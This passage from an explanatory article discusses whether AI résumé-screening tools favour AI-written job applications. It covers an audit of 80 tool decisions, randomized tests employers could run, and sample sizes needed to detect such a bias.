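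People also audited 80 of the tool's decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed. This is the safer mistake, since people can still reject a weak application at the next stage but never see a good one that the tool has failed. The tool had rejected the other two applications. On re-review, one rejection turned out to be correct, and reviewers thought the other application would not have reached the semifinals anyway.

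The audit is reassuring about quality in general, but it doesn't compare AI-written applications with human-written ones. If AI prose had helped some of the eight applications that the tool judged too leniently, they would look like any other weak application that got through. With only 80 decisions, even a sizeable preference could go unnoticed. Repeating the audit and asking applicants how they wrote their submissions would take little effort.

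### Field data that would settle the matter

Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the hiring experiment, says in the University of Washington article that outsiders can almost never get real hiring data because it is sensitive and raises privacy concerns. But employers already hold most of the data and could run the necessary tests themselves or with a researcher under contract.

The record for each application would need to show how much AI the applicant used, what the screening model received, the score it gave, and what people decided before and after seeing that score. To learn how much AI applicants used, the employer could ask them anonymously after the decision, or offer an AI writing tool to a random half of those willing to take part.

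Three randomized changes to the process would then distinguish between most of the explanations. The employer could mix a sample of applications the model rejected with those it passed, and send them to people to see whether they would reject the same ones. It could hide the model's verdict from some recruiters to measure how much the others defer to it. It could also remove the AI-use statement from some applications to measure the disclosure penalty among people making real hiring decisions.

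A biased filter would be fairly easy to detect. In the invented example above, the model passed 28% of AI applications and 12% of human ones, and about 100 applications of each kind would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A difference in final outcomes is much harder to measure directly because so few applicants get a job. In the same example, 2.2% of AI applications and 1.8% of human ones lead to a job, and detecting that difference would take about 32,000 of each. Most employers would do better to measure each stage separately and multiply the results, provided that they measure the human stage on applications that passed the filter.

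To find out whether the model was wrong to prefer AI-written applications, the employer would have to track how well people did in the job, including some whom the model had rejected. Hiring records alone wouldn't show this, even if they were complete. If people with AI-written applications did as well as others with the same score, the preference would at least be harmless to the employer. If they did worse, the chatbot's writing would have inflated their scores.
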